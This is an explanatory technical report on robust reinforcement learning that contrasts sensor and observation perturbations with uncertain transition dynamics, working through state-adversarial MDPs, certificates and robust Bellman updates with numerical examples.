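# Observation perturbations versus transition and dynamics uncertainty in robust reinforcement learning

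## Where error enters an agent's decision loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a game character, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Because trial and error on real machines is slow and expensive, many agents learn in a simulator that only approximates the world they will work in. An agent can fail in the real world because its sensor readings are wrong, as when GPS places a car in the wrong lane. It can also fail with perfect sensors if the road is icier or the load heavier than anything in training, so that the car responds differently to the brake. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of agents that still perform acceptably under such errors.

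Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe early studies that concentrated on uncertain dynamics and adversarial opponents, and more recent ones that stress the need to distinguish the sources of uncertainty. They illustrate poor observation with an agent that must cross a deep valley by one of two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. With a clear view the agent may prefer the short bridge, but in heavy fog the wide one may be safer. The fog affects only the agent's view of the bridges. To extend the example, rotten planks would introduce uncertainty in the dynamics, because the agent could fall through even if it saw exactly where every plank was.

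Stating the difference exactly takes a model of decision-making, and nearly everyone in the field uses the same one.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts in a sequence of time steps. Consider a robot that must deliver a parcel to a door in cell 8 of a corridor divided into one-metre cells. At each step the process is in a *state* s, here the number of the robot's cell, and the agent chooses an *action* a, here *forward* or *turn right*. The *transition kernel* P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. *Forward* moves the robot one cell ahead with probability 0.9; with probability 0.1 the wheels slip and it stays put. Each step also yields a number, the *reward* r. Going forward yields −1, for the time and battery it uses. Turning right in cell 8 delivers the parcel, yields 10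 and ends the run. Turning right anywhere else scrapes the wall, yields −5 and leaves the robot where it was.

The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, earlier history makes no difference to the probabilities of what comes next. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A cell number is enough for a robot that stops completely after every step, but if the robot coasts, the state must also include its speed, just as the state of their pick-and-place arm includes the velocities of its joints.

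A *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines policies broadly, as rules that may depend on the whole history of states and actions and may choose at random. The simplest kind, the stationary deterministic policy, always takes the same action in a given state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

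The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. A γ close to 1 makes the agent give more weight to distant rewards, but Grand-Clément notes that most solution algorithms slow down in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

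The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

A sensible policy for the corridor goes forward as far as cell 8 and turns right there, so V(8) is 10. When the robot moves forward from cell 7, it receives a reward of −1 and reaches cell 8 with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the equation is V(7) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V(7)), which gives V(7) ≈ 7.80. This value depends on the *nominal model*, the kernel that the designers assumed, and on the policy receiving the right cell number.

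### One time step in the corridor

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensing hardware therefore usually fall outside the agent, leaving only the rule that turns inputs into commands. Under this definition, a faulty scanner and a slippery floor are both problems in the environment. An ordinary, fully observable MDP can represent the slippery floor through its transition function P, but not the faulty scanner, because it assumes that the policy receives the complete and correct state.

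*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, places a "disruptor" at each stage of the loop. Suppose a robot is in cell 7, one cell short of the door where it should turn right. Error can enter through the observation: the laser scanner picks up a reflection from a glass panel and reports cell 8, so the policy turns right one cell too early. Error can also enter through the action, as when the scanner is correct and the policy commands *forward*, but a faulty motor controller swings the robot into the wall. Or the sensors and motors both work, but a freshly waxed floor lowers the probability that *forward* succeeds from 0.9 to 0.5. The environment then returns the next state and a reward, and the loop starts again.

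| Error | Policy receives | Robot executes | Chance that *forward* succeeds | Expected return from cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | cell 7 | forward | 0.9 | 7.80 |
| Observation, for one step | cell 8 | turn right | 0.9 | 2.02 |
| Action, for one step | cell 7 | turn right | 0.9 | 2.02 |
| Transition, for the whole run | cell 7 | forward | 0.5 | 6.36 |

The returns follow from invented numbers, so their order does not show which error is worse in practice. In the two middle rows, the scanner fault and the motor fault leave the same scrape on the same wall, and an investigator could not tell which fault occurred from a record of the robot's positions. The investigator would need to know what the policy received and what it commanded.

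Gu and colleagues also allow for a corrupted reward signal. Corrupted rewards matter while an agent is learning, but a finished policy does not use rewards to choose actions. Nakanishi and colleagues therefore treat reward corruption as a problem of training, not deployment.

### The defining difference

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish observation perturbations from uncertain dynamics by whether the agent observes the true state. In their setting, an adversary changes only what the agent observes, and the environment still moves on from the true state. Their example is a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. When the dynamics are uncertain, the agent observes the true state and acts on it, but the environment's response changes. They recommend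 modeling uncertain dynamics for shifts in physical parameters such as mass or length.

Observation errors and dynamics errors affect different terms of the Bellman equation. If the sensors report ν(s) when the true state is s, the agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)) instead of π(a|s), while the transition kernel P stays the same. A dynamics error replaces P with another kernel, so the agent still acts on the true state but the distribution of next states changes. The state-adversarial MDP formalises observation error by letting an adversary replace s with any state in a permitted set. Robust MDPs address dynamics error by judging a policy by its worst kernel, and domain randomization does so by training the policy on many randomly drawn simulators. Here "adversary" is a mathematical device that covers bad luck as well as malice. The partially observable MDP already models sensor noise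 with known statistics, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its fixed observation probabilities cannot represent a worst case.

An observation error affects the environment through the action the agent takes in response, and the next decision starts from the resulting state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along a trajectory as a difference from supervised learning, where misreading one image does not affect the next. An agent can also choose a poor action when its observations are accurate, if the dynamics differ from those it was trained on. For example, a robot trained on a dry floor picks actions that suit a dry floor even after the floor has been waxed, while designers who had known about the wax might have sent it by another corridor.

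*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, sorts methods into four groups by what an imagined adversary controls. In transition-robust designs, the adversary picks the transition kernel from a permitted set. In disturbance-robust designs, it applies external forces to the agent, which can stand in for a change in mass or friction. In action-robust designs, it alters the agent's actions, and in observation-robust designs, it distorts the agent's perception of the state. The survey focuses mainly on variations in the environment's parameters and treats all four designs as ways to handle them, because an agent misled about its state experiences the outcome as a change in the dynamics. That is true from the agent's side, but an engineer would repair faulty observations differently from changed dynamics.

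Action errors are harder to classify. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of simulated piano playing, groups them with observation errors as perturbations of the "signals" between agent and environment, and treats changes to gravity and friction separately as perturbations of the environment itself. But if errors are divided by whether they corrupt the agent's information about the true state, action errors belong with the dynamics, because the policy chose its action on correct information. For example, if one *forward* command in ten comes out as a right turn, the chance of reaching cell 8 falls from 0.9 to 0.81, which has the same effect on the policy as a slightly worse floor.

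### Other road users, late images and misjudged speeds

Other road users make up much of a vehicle's environment, and their behaviour is part of the transition, so a wrong forecast of how they will move counts as a dynamics error in this report. The next state of a junction depends on whether the pedestrian at the kerb steps out, just as the robot's next cell depends on the grip of the floor. Failing to detect the pedestrian or detecting her in the wrong place is an observation error, while detecting her correctly but expecting her to wait when she walks is a dynamics error.

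Gu and colleagues also classify human behaviour under the environment. Moos and colleagues are less consistent. They treat other agents as a matter of dynamics when they explain that agents whose policies change make the environment non-stationary for a single learner. Yet they classify experiments by Gleave and colleagues under observation robustness. In those experiments, a simulated robot learned to defeat an opponent largely through how it appeared in the opponent's observations, without tampering with any sensor. The observations were accurate, so by the convention above the case belongs with the dynamics. One could instead treat a pedestrian's intention as a hidden part of the present state, so that a bad forecast becomes a bad estimate, but this would make the line between observation and dynamics errors very hard to apply to a real accident, because positions and speeds leave traces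 in a sensor log and intentions do not.

A camera image that arrives late shows an earlier state. If a robot moves at one metre per second and its images arrive a fifth of a second late, it acts on a position 20 centimetres behind its real one. This is an observation error because the policy does not receive the present state, and Gu and colleagues list time delays together with sensor noise. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that shares two authors with the earlier one, gives latency its own category beside observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, and includes delays in acting as well as in observing. One argument for this is that designers can define the state as the last position received plus all commands issued since, in which case the policy receives its state exactly and the delay becomes part of the transition kernel.

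A misestimated speed can look like a dynamics error. Suppose a robot reads its speed as 1 metre per second but travels 1.5 metres in the next second. If speed is part of the state, the error is in the reading, because the kernel correctly predicts that a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second will travel that far. If the designers instead give the policy only positions and build a typical speed into the model, no sensor misreports anything, and the same half-metre discrepancy is an error in the kernel. The label therefore depends on what the designers put into the state. Once they have settled that, a counterfactual helps classify the error. If giving the policy the true present state would have removed the mistake, the error was one of observation.

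### Total variation distance and certificates

A false observation does harm only if it changes what the policy does, so analyzing its effect requires a measure of the distance between two distributions over actions. The usual measure is *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a policy goes forward with probability 0.9 and turns right with probability 0.1 in cell 7, but does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 in cell 8. The probability of each action differs by 0.7, so the distance is 0.7. For any finite number of actions, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. The same measure applies to kernels, and the distance between the dry and waxed floors for *forward*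 is 0.4.

A *certificate* is a proved bound on an action or a return that holds for every perturbation in a stated set. For example, if a scanner reports position in metres and engineers prove that the network commands *forward* for every reading within 30 centimetres of the robot's true position, they have a certificate on an action. Moos and colleagues recount that methods for finding such bounds came from computer vision, where researchers wanted to know how much a small change in a network's input can change its output. Zhang and colleagues bound the return instead. They show that an observation adversary can reduce a policy's value by at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions in a true state and in any permitted false one.

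Unlike a test, a certificate covers every case in the set, not just those somebody tried, but it guarantees nothing outside the set. If the reflection shifts the reading by a metre, a proof for shifts of up to 30 centimetres doesn't apply, and only measurements of the real scanner can show which radius to certify. The bound may also be too loose to use. Returns in the corridor always lie between −50, for scraping the wall forever, and 10, so a proof that an adversary lowers the robot's return by at most 100 is valid but useless. A stable action also need not be a good one. A network that commands *forward* whatever its input would earn a perfect certificate but never deliver a parcel.

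The certified bound on the action still holds on the waxed floor because it depends only on the network, so the robot keeps commanding *forward* even though its wheels spin. The bound on the return is no longer guaranteed, because its proof assumed the original transition kernel, which the wax changes.

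## Theory of corrupted observations

A single false reading reduced the corridor robot's return by about six points. A reflection from a glass panel lasts more than one step, so a worst-case analysis must allow the false reading to recur whenever it does harm. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues allows this. It is a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), in which S, A, R and γ are the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, and p is the transition kernel, written P above. The new element, B, maps each true state s to the set B(s) of permitted reports.

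The adversary is a function ν that picks one report ν(s) from B(s) for each true state s. As before, the policy acts on the report, while the environment transitions from the true state. In simulated robotics, B(s) is usually a small box around s that contains every reading whose coordinates are each within ε of the true values.

Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This assumption does not weaken the adversary against a fixed memoryless policy, because choosing the false reports is then an ordinary MDP, and ordinary MDPs have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In this MDP, the adversary's actions are the members of B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

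### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

For a given π and ν, the Bellman equation holds with π(a|ν(s)) in place of π(a|s). To find the worst ν, Zhang and colleagues take the minimum over the permitted reports in each state. This defines an operator L, which turns any table of guessed values V into a new table:

(LV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

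The policy's worst-case value is the table that L leaves unchanged.

There is exactly one such table, and applying L repeatedly converges to it, because L is a contraction. If two tables differ by at most d in any state, then for any one report their sums differ by at most γd, because the sums use the same action probabilities, kernel and rewards and differ only in the term γV(s'), which is averaged over next states. The report that minimises the second sum therefore gives a first sum at most γd higher, so the first minimum is at most γd above the second. The same holds with the tables swapped. Each application of L thus multiplies the largest difference between the tables by at most γ, and the claim follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem.

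In the corridor, suppose the panel can make cell 7 read as cell 8 and every other reading is right. The undisturbed value of cell 7 is 7.80. Applying L once gives −5 + 0.9 × 7.80 = 2.02, the value if the agent gets a single false reading. Further applications give −3.18, then −7.86, and the values approach −50, the return for scraping the wall forever. An adversary that can falsify the reading only in cell 7 can therefore lower the policy's value there from 7.80 to −50.

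### A problem with no best policy

Every ordinary finite MDP has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every state. Zhang and colleagues show that an SA-MDP may have none. Their example has three states in a ring and two actions, staying put and moving to the next state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other.

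| Policy | Worst-case value from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9, whatever the report | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

With true observations, the first policy is optimal and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary reports S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3. Six of the eight deterministic policies, including this one, choose different actions for different states, and all six earn nothing under attack because the adversary can always trigger the wrong action. The other two take the same action whatever the observation.

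The coin does too, earning half a point per step from any state. By the theorem, no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin from all three states. This is a narrower claim than "random beats deterministic". The coin beats all eight deterministic policies from S1, but if runs begin equally often in each state, always staying averages 67 and the coin averages 50.

Even when randomised policies are allowed, no policy is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as always staying does, and also earn something from S1. To earn anything from S1, it must sometimes move on after some report, but the adversary can then make the same report in S2 and S3 and reduce the return there below 100. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, shows this trade-off. Staying with probability 0.9 beats the coin from every state but earns a third less than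 always staying from S2. A designer who knows where runs begin can still look for the best policy for that start.

Zhang and colleagues suggest policies with memory as further work. Memory helps a great deal in the ring if the agent can see its rewards. The agent stays once, and if it gets no reward it must be in S1, so it moves on and then stays for good. This earns 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states. It still isn't optimal from every state, because an agent that moves on first can earn 100 from S1, and the agent has no history to guide its first choice. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), which applies the SA-MDP to language models, overstates the 2020 results when it lists among them that optimal policies must be history-dependent or randomised. The theorems show only that some SA-MDPs have no optimal memoryless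 policy. Many others, such as any in which the adversary is too weak to matter, have an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless.

### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that problems like the ring are rare. They assume that every false state the adversary may report has the same best action under Q* as the true state, where Q*(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Their theorem that the policy that is optimal without an adversary is also optimal against the strongest one follows almost directly from this assumption. That policy takes the same action whatever the adversary reports, so it loses nothing, and no policy under attack can earn more than the unattacked optimum.

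Read literally, the assumption is too strong for a continuous state space. Any two states are connected by a chain of small steps, so if every state shares its best action with all its neighbours within ε, a single action is best everywhere. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adversary instead. Its intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP) keeps only the states in B(s) that have the same best action as s. In the ring, this leaves only the swap of S2 and S3, and the ordinary policy still gets 100. In the corridor, it removes the only harmful reflection, which makes cell 7 look like cell 8.

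Li and colleagues argue that the restriction removes very little. They prove that the two sets differ only near states where two actions tie for best or where Q* jumps, and they estimate the volume of this region at about εᵈ for a state with d coordinates. That estimate is right for isolated points, but when Q* is continuous, the states where the best action switches, say from coasting to braking, usually form a surface that divides the state space, and the volume within ε of a surface shrinks only in proportion to ε. Volume is also a poor guide to how often an agent visits a region. A balancing robot, for example, spends most of its time near the posture where pushing left and pushing right are equally good.

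Their experiments do support the claim for one kind of error. On four Atari games, agents trained by their method scored almost the same with and without an attack that searched for the most harmful small change to the pixels. Such a change leaves the ball in the same place on the screen, so the image still contains what the agent needs. A GPS error that puts a car in the next lane is different because the false reading is a valid reading of another state, where a different action is best.

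Even if the ordinary optimal policy is already robust to small pixel changes, ordinary training produces fragile agents. Both papers attribute this to training that makes the average error in the learned Q function small, rather than the largest error. They construct an MDP in which a Q function with a tiny average error picks a wrong action in very few states, but nearly every state is within ε of one of them. Keeping the largest error small confines the vulnerable states in that MDP to a band about 2ε wide.

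### A bound on the lost return

Without a guaranteed optimum, one can still ask how much a given policy loses. The total variation bound of Zhang and colleagues answers this. In full, it limits the loss from any starting state to

α × the largest TV between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), for any s and any ŝ in B(s),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|. The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy in the same MDP and applies an existing bound on how far the values of two policies can differ. The constant α contains the discount factor and the largest reward but nothing else about the environment.

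The bound is loose because it is so general. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19,802. If false readings can shift the policy's action probabilities by at most 0.01, the bound on the loss is about 198. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy could lose more than 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the designers would have to keep the shift below about 0.0005.

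The bound is loose mostly because it assumes so little, and less because of slack in the proof. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step while an adversary's reports make it err with probability 0.01 at each step. If an error only changes that step's reward from 1 to −1, the agent's return falls from 100 to 98. If an error sends the agent off a cliff, after which every step earns −1, the return falls from 100 to about −0.5. The TV is 0.01 in both cases, so any bound that depends only on TV, γ and the size of the rewards must be loose enough to cover the second.

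Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use the same α in a bound that designers can compute from a network's weights. They multiply norms of the layers' weights to limit how fast the outputs can change with the input. Deleting weights cannot increase those norms, so it cannot worsen the guarantee. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose in practice. The bound is also tightest for a network with no weights left, which ignores its input.

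The theorem has had more influence as a guide for training. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the policy's actions at the true state and at the worst nearby state, and the resulting agents hold up better under attack. The penalty relies only on the theorem's result that smaller differences are safer, not on the size of α.

### Certificates on actions and on returns

A penalty encourages stable actions but doesn't guarantee them for a particular network. One way to get a guarantee is to build stability into the network's architecture. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a network whose action scores each change by at most ε when no input coordinate changes by more than ε. The top score can then fall by at most ε and the runner-up can rise by at most ε, so the chosen action stays the same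 as long as the gap between them exceeds 2ε.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify ordinary networks by smoothing them. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the reading many times over and average the network's estimate of each action's value. Averages of this kind change slowly with the input. If q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the action cannot change for any perturbation of length up to

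r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.026. More noise makes the averages smoother but also pulls q₁ and q₂ together, so σ needs tuning for each task. In the game Pong the radius rises and falls periodically as the ball travels back and forth.

If every action in a run is certified, the return is certified too, because the perturbations cannot change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues certified every action of one agent in Pong against changes of 1/255 in pixel brightness, but fewer than half the actions in the game RoadRunner. When an action is uncertified, a perturbation may change it and so alter the rest of the run. CROP therefore searches the possible runs. In a deterministic environment, it follows every action that a perturbation of size ε could trigger at each step,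 and reports the lowest return in the resulting tree. The tree grows quickly, and Wu and colleagues obtained non-zero bounds in Pong only for a narrow range of small perturbations.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly and let individual actions change. A Pong player can afford a wrong move while the ball is flying away. Their agent adds Gaussian noise to its own observations, and the adversary has a budget b for the whole episode, measured as the length of all its perturbations strung together, which it may spend where it likes. If the agent reaches some score with probability q when nobody interferes, it still reaches that score under attack with probability at least

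Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − b/σ).

For q = 0.9 and b = σ this gives 0.61. The hard part of the proof is that an adversary can adapt to the agent's reactions, which breaks the usual argument for image classifiers. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an adaptive adversary achieves no more than one that uses its whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation. They also construct an environment and a policy that attain the bound, so improving it requires more assumptions about the task.

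For Pong and for Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the smoothed agent's guaranteed score exceeded the score an undefended agent achieved under attack. The Pong result covers a single point, which takes about 100 steps. If an adversary perturbs every observation by 0.1σ, the combined ℓ2 norm of the perturbations is σ after 100 steps and 10σ after 10,000, when the guaranteed probability is almost zero. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates fail to scale to a full game.

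*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another way to certify the return, using convex optimisation, and objects that CROP, the earlier method for certifying both actions and rewards, handles only adversaries that do not adapt. This objection applies to the CROP bounds that smooth a whole trajectory at once, but not to its tree search, which already covers every action an adaptive adversary could provoke.

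Like the total variation bound, all these return certificates hold the true kernel fixed. CROP defines the clean and the perturbed return with the same transition function and searches in that same environment. Policy smoothing needs no model of the environment, but Kumar and colleagues estimated the agent's scores from 10,000 episodes in the simulator, so their certificates apply to the simulator's dynamics. If a waxed floor lowers the undisturbed success rate from 0.9 to 0.6, the guarantee for b = σ drops from 0.61 to 0.23. Certificates on actions still hold on the waxed floor, but engineers usually compute them for states visited in test runs, and the robot can slip into states that nobody checked.

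### The price of training against an adversary

Robust training also affects how an agent performs when its sensors work. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured this on four walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They compared standard policy optimisation, which maximises the ordinary return, with adversarially robust policy optimisation, which maximises the return against the strongest observation adversary. They also tested each policy against six attacks. The last two columns give the average return under the attack that lowered it most.

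| Task | ε | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the return in clean conditions by between 32% and 72%. It did protect against the six attacks, though a seventh might do more damage, since these are the worst cases found and not proven worst cases. If some runs meet the worst attack and the rest meet none, the robust policy has the higher average return only when attacks affect more than 44% of runs on Ant, 52% on Hopper and about 73% on the other two. Even below these thresholds, the owner of a robot that breaks when it falls may accept a slow gait to avoid rare disasters.

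The earlier experiments of Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of robust training on clean return can differ between methods on the same task. At the same ε, their penalty raised the clean return on Hopper from 3,168 to 3,704, and one version of it raised the clean return on Walker2d from 4,620 to 4,912. Feeding attacked observations to the agent in half of its training steps cut the clean Hopper return to 174. Their results under attack are not comparable with the later ones, because the 2025 tests included stronger attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

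Li and colleagues attribute the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance to the search for a policy rather than to the objective. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. They argue that a full-strength adversary creates many such stopping points at policies that are robust but slow, because a step towards a faster gait initially makes the agent more vulnerable. Moderating the adversary during training consistently outperformed training against the strongest one. But their claim that standard and robust training share the same optimal policy relies on the ISA-MDP. When a sensor can confuse states that call for different actions, even a perfect optimiser may have to sacrifice some ordinary performance for robustness. In the ring example, an agent with true observations can obtain a value of 100 from every state, but no memoryless policy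 can guarantee that under attack.

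## Theory of uncertain transitions

The return certificates described so far assume that the simulator's transition kernel is the true one. A *robust MDP* drops that assumption and makes a generous one about the sensors. The agent receives the true state at every step, but its designers know only that the kernel lies somewhere in an *uncertainty set* 𝒫. They judge a policy by its return R(π, P) under the worst kernel in the set, and look for the policy that does best by this standard:

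max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

Grand-Clément traces the robust MDP model back to 1973. Its modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to solve many robust MDPs by updating values state by state. Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to wider classes of uncertainty sets in 2013.

The designers fix π first. An imagined opponent, called "nature" in the literature, then picks P knowing π. Suppose the corridor robot's designers believe *forward* succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. A slip never helps this robot, so the worst kernel has a success probability of 0.5 in every cell, and the guaranteed return from cell 7 is 6.36, the same as on the waxed floor. In most problems the worst kernel is harder to find, because a change that hurts the agent in one state may help it in another.

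### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman update

Suppose a robot must drive across a warehouse and then push a crate over the same floor, which is either rough or polished. Grip helps the wheels but makes the crate harder to push. On the rough floor, driving succeeds with probability 0.9 and pushing with probability 0.5, and on the polished floor these numbers swap. The job therefore succeeds with probability 0.45 on either floor. If an adversary could choose the floor separately for each stage, it would choose a polished floor for driving and a rough one for pushing, and the probability would drop to 0.25.

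*Rectangularity* is the assumption that nature can choose transitions independently at different states. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature chooses a next-state distribution independently for each state-action pair from a set 𝒫(s,a). In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses independently for each state, but constraints may link its choices for different actions in that state. Designers can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular. A guarantee for the enlarged set still holds for the original, but it can be pessimistic, such as a guarantee of 0.25 when the true worst case is 0.45.

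In exchange, the search for the worst kernel splits into many small problems. The Bellman equation for a policy π is a sum over actions, and each term contains only the distribution for its own state and action. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, nature can minimise each term separately:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σₛ' p(s') [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

The separate choices together form a kernel that belongs to 𝒫, so the result is a worst case that nature can really achieve. Without rectangularity this step fails, as it would for the two warehouse floors. To find the best policy as well, the designers replace the average over actions with a maximum:

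V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σₛ' p(s') [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')] ]

This is the robust Bellman equation. Its right-hand side shrinks the difference between any two tables of values by a factor of γ, for the same reason that the operator L does in the theory of corrupted observations. Repeated updates therefore converge to the equation's only solution.

An (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, just like an ordinary MDP. Nature's worst distribution for an action does not depend on how often the agent takes that action, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. In an s-rectangular robust MDP, randomising can help a great deal. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, give an example in which one action gives a reward of 50 with probability x and 100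 otherwise, another gives 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise, and nature picks x between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that always takes the same action has a worst-case expected reward of 55. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the action, and nature must choose x before seeing how the coin lands, its worst-case expected reward is 75.

### One update by hand

A robot at a junction can take a short corridor or a long one. Either may bring it to the door, which has a current value of 10, or leave it stuck, with a value of 0. The short corridor also passes an open stairwell, and falling in has a value of −20. The reward is −1 for entering the short corridor and −2 for entering the long one, and γ is 0.9. The uncertainty set for each action contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the nominal one.

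The worst case in such a ball moves 0.1 of probability from the most valuable next state to the least valuable.

| Corridor and distribution | Door (10) | Stuck (0) | Stairs (−20) | Updated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, nominal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.2 |
| Short, worst in the ball | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Long, nominal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Long, worst without stairs | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 4.3 |
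| Long, worst with stairs allowed | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

For the short corridor, the worst case is −1 + 0.9 × (0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.15 × 20) = 3.5. Under the nominal model, the short corridor has the higher value, 6.2 to 5.2. If nature may only change the probabilities of outcomes that the nominal model already allows, the long corridor has the higher value under the robust update, 4.3 to 3.5, so the junction's value is 4.3. A full algorithm repeats this calculation for every state until the values converge.

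A plain total variation ball is not restricted to known outcomes, so it also contains distributions in which the long corridor has a stairwell that nobody has seen there. With this ball, the short corridor is again the better choice, 3.5 to 2.5. The radius is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on which outcomes the designers consider possible.

The calculation is fast even with many next states. Suilen and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the next states by value, then shifts probability from the top of the list to the bottom. They measure the radius by the sum of absolute differences, so the ball above has radius 0.2 in their units.

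### How hard the general problem is

The type of set determines both how complicated the optimal policy may have to be and how hard it is to compute a given policy's worst-case return. For convex sets, meaning those that contain every mixture of their members, Suilen and colleagues summarise the results of Wiesemann and colleagues, which assume that nature picks its kernel once and keeps it:

| Convex uncertainty set | Kind of policy that suffices | Computing a policy's worst case |
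|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial time |
| s-rectangular | memoryless, randomised | polynomial time |
| Non-rectangular | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |

Grand-Clément proves that computing the worst-case return is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some tour of a map visits every town once and ends where it began. A traveller earns 1 in the starting town and 0 elsewhere. The traveller has no choices to make, and nature sets the probability of each road. Nature's choices in different towns are linked because the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as those of the roads out do. Nature lowers the return by delaying the traveller's next visit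 to the start, but with n towns the constraint keeps the average time between visits at n steps or fewer. The worst-case return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals that bound only if a full tour exists, so a fast algorithm for computing the worst case would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

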